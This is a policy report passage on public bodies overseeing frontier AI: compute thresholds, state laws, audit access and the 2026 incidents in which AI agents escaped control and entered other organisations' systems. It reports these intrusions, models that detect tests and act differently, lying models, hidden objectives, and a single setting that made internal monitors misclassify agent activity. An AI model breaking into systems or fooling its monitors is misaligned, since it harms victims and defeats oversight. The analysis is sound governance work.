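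Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. The mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.ai, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The supporters' reply works well for companions but less well for political chatbots, which persuade people through their content. The obvious compromise is to require campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to an AI. This would protect voters from one kind of deception without banning any argument. But it may not make the AI less persuasive, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

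## Public bodies and frontier models since 2023

The laws on manipulation cover what an AI product does to its users. Since 2023 governments have also tried to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before anyone knows which products will run on them. Britain, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations have each created a body to study or test these models. Only the EU's body can compel companies to act, and it gained its full powers in August 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that some of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had got into other organisations' computers without permission.

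### Testing by agreement

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament. Its researchers test models, often before their public release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. They need developers' agreement to do this, and no statute lets the institute demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

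The American counterpart also dates from November 2023 and relies on agreement. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The new name suggests a dual mandate like the Atomic Energy Commission's, but the centre issues no licences, so it has fewer chances to favour an industry than the commission had.

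CAISSI is also very small. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

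Its chain of command is changing too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff report informally to a White House office, which is a looser arrangement. Some people think the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The critics have the better case while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders can't check what the White House says against the centre's own reports.

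The centre still contributes to several voluntary schemes. In June Trump ordered a system that would let the government examine frontier models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had settled how to test the models' hacking abilities. In October the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. These include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

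### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. It supervises companies that make general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. Officials can use them in stages:

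1. They ask a company for documents and other information. They can fine it for answers that are wrong or misleading.
2. If the answers are not enough, they evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. They can order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.
4. They can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

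A developer with sales of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million.

The EU's AI Office answers to the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen. The European Parliament can question her and can dismiss the whole Commission, but not an individual commissioner. Voters therefore have only distant control over the office, but one politician would find it harder to silence than a small unit in a national ministry. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts. The office both regulates AI and runs programmes to promote it in Europe.

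The European Commission used the first of its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act, the formal request for information, within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale, and the Commission did not name the companies that received it. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

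### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. Every year they summarise the research on AI's risks and benefits for a meeting of all UN member states, but they may not recommend policies or cover military AI. The panel resembles the UN's climate science panel much more than the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is most useful to the many countries that have no testing institute and would otherwise depend on what companies or larger governments tell them.

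| Body | What it may do | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers share, publish findings, advise | A minister, who answers to Parliament |
| US CAISSI | Test models that developers share, write voluntary standards | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict them, fine companies | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
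| UN scientific panel | Summarise research | The UN General Assembly |

### How to count training computation

A body with legal powers needs a test for what those powers cover, and most laws on frontier models use a compute threshold. These laws measure the total operations used in training, whereas Hibbard's 2003 draft used the speed of the machine.

One way to estimate the total starts from the model's design. A language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and it learns from text that its developer has split into short pieces, or tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple rule:

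training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

The other way starts from the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 9 × 10^18 operations a second, reaching 10^25 operations in about 13 days and 10^26 in about 129. An inspector can use one method to check the other, because the owner of a rented data centre also has records of how many chips the company used and for how long.

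| Rule | Threshold in training operations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on which models count as "general-purpose" | 10^23 | The model can generate text, speech, images or video |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 | The Commission can add models below the threshold |
| President Biden's order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | Lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
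| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |

Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below all the main American ones. Under the EU rules, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

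### Why legislators add other tests

Compute has the practical advantage that a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model performed about as well as leading American ones. A developer can also improve a model's answers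 by letting it work on each question for longer, and a measure of training compute leaves out that extra computation. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, warned in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for a fixed threshold.

As chips become cheaper, more ordinary models will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, while more efficient training lets dangerous models stay below it. Legislators cannot solve both problems by moving the threshold, because raising it would let more dangerous models through and lowering it would catch more ordinary ones. The EU therefore presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities and number of users, and can change the figure without a new law.

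California and New York added a revenue threshold to their laws mainly to spare universities and start-ups. Revenue is easy to check, but the threshold misses well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars without a product. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws cover companies based on features such as their spending on AI research. They reasoned that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it handles unreleased models.

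A capability test would fit the purpose best, since a model that can break into computers is dangerous however its developer trained it. But the result depends on how hard the testers try, and the developer has little reason to make them try harder. Capability therefore works better as a reason for extra scrutiny than as the only criterion for deciding which models the rules cover.

### California, New York and Illinois

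Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match California's law more closely.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; file information with the state |
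| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Outside auditor | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

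Illinois has since passed its own law, which adds a duty to hire an outside auditor.

The auditor matters because the other two laws mostly hold developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. The state can punish a developer for breaking its framework. This lets the rules change as fast as the technology, but the laws do little to constrain a developer that writes a weak framework. An auditor can at least tell the state whether the developer follows the framework it wrote.

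State AI laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, arguing that companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules.

### The incidents of 2026

The intrusions that came to light in 2026 tested how quickly the public would learn of a failure inside an AI company. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

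Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, the earliest incident dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure.

The Australian case is the easiest to reconstruct because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates:

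- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after a review of past training and testing.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email. They confirmed the weakness in the website four days later.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it.

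Counting by Australian dates, the email came 83 days after the breach, and the news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after it. The delay had several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Period | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents during training |
| OpenAI recorded it until it told Australia | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
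| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | A dedicated contact point in government |

If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the breach, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

The government was unlikely to notice either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI accepted that the breach might have gone unnoticed without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with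 partial information". He also supported compulsory reporting.

California's law would probably not have helped, although OpenAI is based there. It counts a loss of control over a model as a serious incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics website fits neither description well. Legislators wrote these definitions to exclude minor faults, but a minor break-in by an agent can be an early warning of a serious one.

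### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Companies would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan has no draft law, start date or threshold. The plan describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

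The Australian government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, but has not released the full review. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that one recommendation commits the government to consider, but not to create, a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the model intended, because a court would look only at the company's precautions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the Australian Computer Society asking where the government would find people qualified to test the models.

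A parliamentary committee published its own final report soon afterwards, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to punish the companies that file them, although regulators could still investigate independently. Such protection makes companies more willing to admit failures, as it does for airlines. It also lets careless companies avoid some of the consequences, so independent investigation has to be a real possibility.

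### Europe's first case

The European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October to ask what had happened and whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts on 9 October. She told them that Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testing organisations had also lost control of agents.

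The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Bloomberg story, cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

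The dispute is over whether the AI Act applied to these agents. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it did not. A Commission official replied that the act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Two provisions support the official's view. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from development as well as from use. But nobody at these companies meant to run a test in real-world conditions, and a court might decide that an accident is not a test.

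If the companies won, the EU would have no power over a model during the months when its developer knows least about it. Even if the Commission won on its official's reasoning, the act would apply only after a model had escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first test of whether the law covers such cases.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

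The companies also made promises. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

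An embedded evaluator works inside a company and has continuing access to its models. Outside testers have usually seen a nearly finished model for a limited time, so they would have had little chance of noticing what an unreleased model did in June. An evaluator with access to the training records might have noticed the Medicare breach during the weeks when OpenAI missed it. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can usually ask an evaluator it has invited in to leave. The Australian committee wants to write such evaluators into law, with "employee-like access". For laboratories that train their models abroad, it suggests relying on other countries' AI safety institutes.

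On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page text, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises, asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems;
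- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- a committee of the company's board to oversee the rest.

Trump described the accord as "self-policing", and no court can enforce it. It is still better than nothing, because it gives journalists and investors a list of promises to ask about. It also covers the right subject, since its first item describes the kind of failure that had just happened. But a company may choose its own auditor, and the accord gives no public body the power to punish a company for ignoring the auditor's findings.

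### The lead over rivals

Trump's main argument against binding rules is that they would help China. Safety work takes time and skilled staff, Chinese companies might not have to do it, and the country with the most capable AI could gain a large military and economic advantage. On this view, a rule that slowed American companies could leave everyone less safe. In the 1950s, American officials made a similar case for building civilian reactors quickly.

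The argument is strongest against compulsory approval before release. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If the government held every new model for a month, it might use up a seventh of that lead. Even this probably overstates the loss, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one.

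The race with China is a weak argument against a duty to report incidents. Emailing a report within 72 hours does not slow research, and OpenAI has said it would support such a duty. The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, so a country with a large market can impose some duties on both sides of the race.

Trump's officials are now considering a reporting duty. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, quotes Clayton as saying that the first meeting set out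 how to make sure companies carry out the accord. He did not say what would happen to a company that failed to carry it out.

The force has 120 days to report, until February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The force must also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do. Democrats in Congress object that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards and lacks congressional authority. Clayton's group can recommend an industry-wide reporting duty, but Congress would probably have to pass it.

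## What an AI oversight body needs in order to work

The Australian government has promised a regulator for frontier AI, and a White House task force is considering a duty to report incidents. The experience of past overseers suggests that such a body needs eight things: a test, which it can update, for what it regulates; access to models and records; prompt reports when something goes wrong; technical staff; independence from both industry and ministers; the power to stop a deployment; a duty to give reasons that others can challenge; and the ability to act across borders. Each has drawbacks, and some conflict with others.

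### A scope test that can change

Any fixed number in a statute is likely to become outdated, as Hibbard's 2003 speed limit did when a single chip passed it. Legislators can avoid this by writing the purpose into the law and letting the regulator set the number. For example, a law could cover models that might seriously help someone attack essential services, and require the regulator to publish a compute threshold every January. The EU already does roughly this, since the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

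The drawback is that an unelected body decides whom it governs, and companies will lobby over every revision. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and one described industry attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by raising its compute thresholds.

The US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes. The Court also requires Congress to authorise major policy choices clearly. A regulator that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model might therefore lose in court, so Congress would have to say explicitly that the regulator may move the threshold.

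### Access to models and records

Outside testers usually send questions to a model and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this "black-box" access with "white-box" access, which lets an auditor examine and alter the model's internal workings. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to related material such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and warns that overly broad access can expose trade secrets or help attackers.

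How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small programs to act as auditors and varied what the programs could access.

- **Unequal treatment.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions usually reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing program was large enough. The model's outputs already contained most of the answer.
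- **Faked answers.** A dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers scored the auditor by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's final predictions scored about 0.5 however many it collected. Full access to the internals raised the average to about 0.69.
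- **Lies by language models.** With 3,000 conversations but no view of the internals, the auditor scored 0.90 on the same scale. With only 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with both advantages 0.98.

The models in the first two tests were tiny, and the researchers already knew the right answers. The lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in its training data, and more access sometimes made the drop larger. A regulator should therefore not expect inside access to provide a reliable lie detector, but such access helps with some questions that outside testing cannot answer. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

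Researchers have also found that models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Until 2015, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and clean up the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI oversight body could similarly compare test results with records of what a model did in ordinary use, but usually only the developer has those records.

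Embedded evaluators can see such records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. An outsider would have struggled to find this flaw.

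The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. By comparison, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that experimental tests of a model's internals would need more than 20 working days.

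Companies reasonably worry about their secrets, but other industries have found ways to protect them. Inspectors of European banks work in lockable offices with read-only access to the banks' systems, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. AI developers still mostly decide for themselves what outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or access to a model's internals.

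### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator cannot investigate an incident it has not heard about. OpenAI told Australia in September about a breach that happened in June. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law defines serious incidents so narrowly that even the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger its reporting duty.

A wider reporting duty could produce more reports than officials can handle. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and break a rule once in every 100,000. If the developer had to report every breach, it would send ten reports a day, and officials might miss the important one. The law could instead require a report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters somebody else's system without permission, and a monthly summary of smaller breaches.

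Britain has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Unless Parliament requires companies to report these incidents, the unit will depend on companies and victims choosing to contact it.

A reporting duty does little good if managers hide an incident or refuse to believe it was serious. The oversight body may then have to rely on staff to report it. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms from its exit agreements after journalists exposed them. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team may have less protection.

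Wider protection for whistleblowers would lead to some mistaken accusations and might expose trade secrets. A confidential channel to the regulator reduces both problems, because officials can check a claim before anyone publishes it.

### Technical staff

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The American centre, CAISI, has $10 million a year, which a bill in Congress would double, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators.

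Developers spend far more. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at over $12 billion, although it does not name a source. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the American centre's annual budget of $10 million in about seven hours and the British institute's, roughly $88 million, in less than three days.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because an inspector can examine a model without building one. METR's work at Anthropic took one person three weeks. But few people can do this work, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that they could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested bringing them into government for "tours of duty". That would fill posts, but many of the recruits would probably return to the industry they had been inspecting.

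### Independence from industry and politicians

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think regulatory capture had occurred in American AI policy, although many worried about companies' influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas public debate has focused on licences that keep out small competitors. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which may have affected the results.

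Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, and counted 249 examples. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. This claim is often self-serving but sometimes true, so counting it as capture assumes part of what the study needs to show. Under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, capture requires a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence.

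One way to capture a regulator is to overwhelm it with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments to American agencies on AI. For their length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is reassuring about public comments, but companies can also influence officials in private meetings.

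Money can compromise a regulator more directly. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in AI credits and access, while the government is spending £165 million. The initiative does not regulate them, but a regulator with such an arrangement might hesitate to anger its donors. A compulsory levy is safer because no company can withdraw it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses.

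techUK, which represents technology companies, also asked the government to give the AI Security Institute more money, and the October budget added £120 million. Companies may value good testing, or they may simply not fear an institute that cannot give them orders.

Shielding an AI oversight body from politicians has become harder in the United States. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's 90-year-old power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress could put AI inspectors in its own branch, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. But the courts do not allow officials whom Congress can dismiss to enforce the law, so these inspectors could examine models and publish findings but not issue orders. Caputo sees one benefit in presidential control, that voters know whom to blame.

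### The power to stop a deployment

Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that a national regulator can stop a popular AI product. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI would probably have acted more slowly if the authority had only been able to give advice.

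The order also had drawbacks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people also used tools that evade such blocks.

Stopping a product that hospitals rely on could do much more damage, so the regulator also needs narrower measures. If the medicine assistant described earlier started ordering double doses, an official could suspend its ordering and leave its reminders running.

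An AI regulator needs some authority over how companies use models internally, because the agents in the 2026 incidents escaped during training and testing. A power that covered only products on sale would not have stopped those incidents. Even with authority over internal use, the regulator cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### Reasons and appeals

A regulator that can shut down a product can also use that power to favour a rival or punish a critic. Published reasons help outsiders notice such abuse, and an appeal lets a court correct it. Companies should not be the only ones who can appeal. If the regulator wrongly approves an AI medicine assistant, its maker has no reason to appeal, but a patients' group does.

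Explaining decisions takes time. Caputo describes how American officials took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard. They had to deal with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction. Consultation may also change little. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Some of those comments may have deserved rejection, but agencies also cite comments to protect themselves in court.

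### Reach across borders

Italy could put pressure on OpenAI because the company wanted Italian customers, but a country's market gives it little leverage over a model that the developer has not released. Australia faced this problem when an unreleased model got into its Medicare statistics.

International air safety rules offer a precedent. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may take part. A similar agreement for AI would have let Australian investigators question OpenAI's staff and read the agent's logs, with American officials present.

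Governments would have to let foreigners examine commercially and militarily valuable systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency eases concerns about this by letting states refuse individual inspectors, but a state could use that right to delay an inspection.

### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had compared the idea to a Supreme Court. In their Knight Institute essay, Cuéllar and Huq worried that corporate bodies like this would replace democratic regulation.

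Meta's Oversight Board has some independence. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it and added $150 million in 2022, so the company cannot easily punish an unwelcome ruling by taking the money back. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the suspension could not be indefinite. Facebook then set a term of two years.

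However, Meta decides what the board can review and controls most of the information the board needs. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a programme called cross-check gave prominent users special treatment. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully open about the programme, even though it was relevant to Trump's case.

The board's recommendations on general policy are only advice. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised the company's haste but could not reverse the changes.

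The board could correct individual mistakes but had little control over the policies that produced them. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions. Evaluators embedded at an AI company's invitation are in a similar position, since the company decides what they may examine.

### Where the conditions conflict

An inspector who finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish the method. But secrecy can hide a regulator's failures, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive facts, while the evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

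A few legislators could read the full version. They should not all be supporters of the industry, since the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission often pressed it to build reactors faster.

Speed and deliberation also conflict. A regulator may have only hours to stop an agent that is attacking other computers, but deciding how much risk the public should accept should take months. The law can separate these decisions. An official could order an immediate halt that lapses after 14 days unless the regulator publishes its reasons and a tribunal agrees. A lay panel could decide beforehand what level of risk justifies a halt. The Cambridge panel had time to deliberate partly because the city council had already paused the riskier experiments.

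Expertise and independence are hard to reconcile because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That experience makes them better at the job but adds to the risk of capture by the industry.

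Banning staff from joining an AI company for a year after they leave the institute would help, but it would put off recruits unless the government paid them during that year. If 20 people left annually on salaries of £150,000, this would cost £3 million a year, or about 4.5 per cent of the institute's budget. Another safeguard, modelled on Britain's embryology authority, would be to let experts advise and vote but keep them in a minority.

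### Can any public body keep up?

A sceptic can accept all these conditions and still doubt that a public body could ever meet them. Companies learn about their models first, and they can outbid the government for almost anyone who could learn as much. The models will also have changed by the time officials have consulted the public, written a rule and defended it in court. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel warns that perhaps only people close to the development of frontier AI can anticipate its new risks.

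*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three. A captured agency could reassure the public without protecting it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies and many other established groups, which could use a central regulator to block products that would benefit everyone else.

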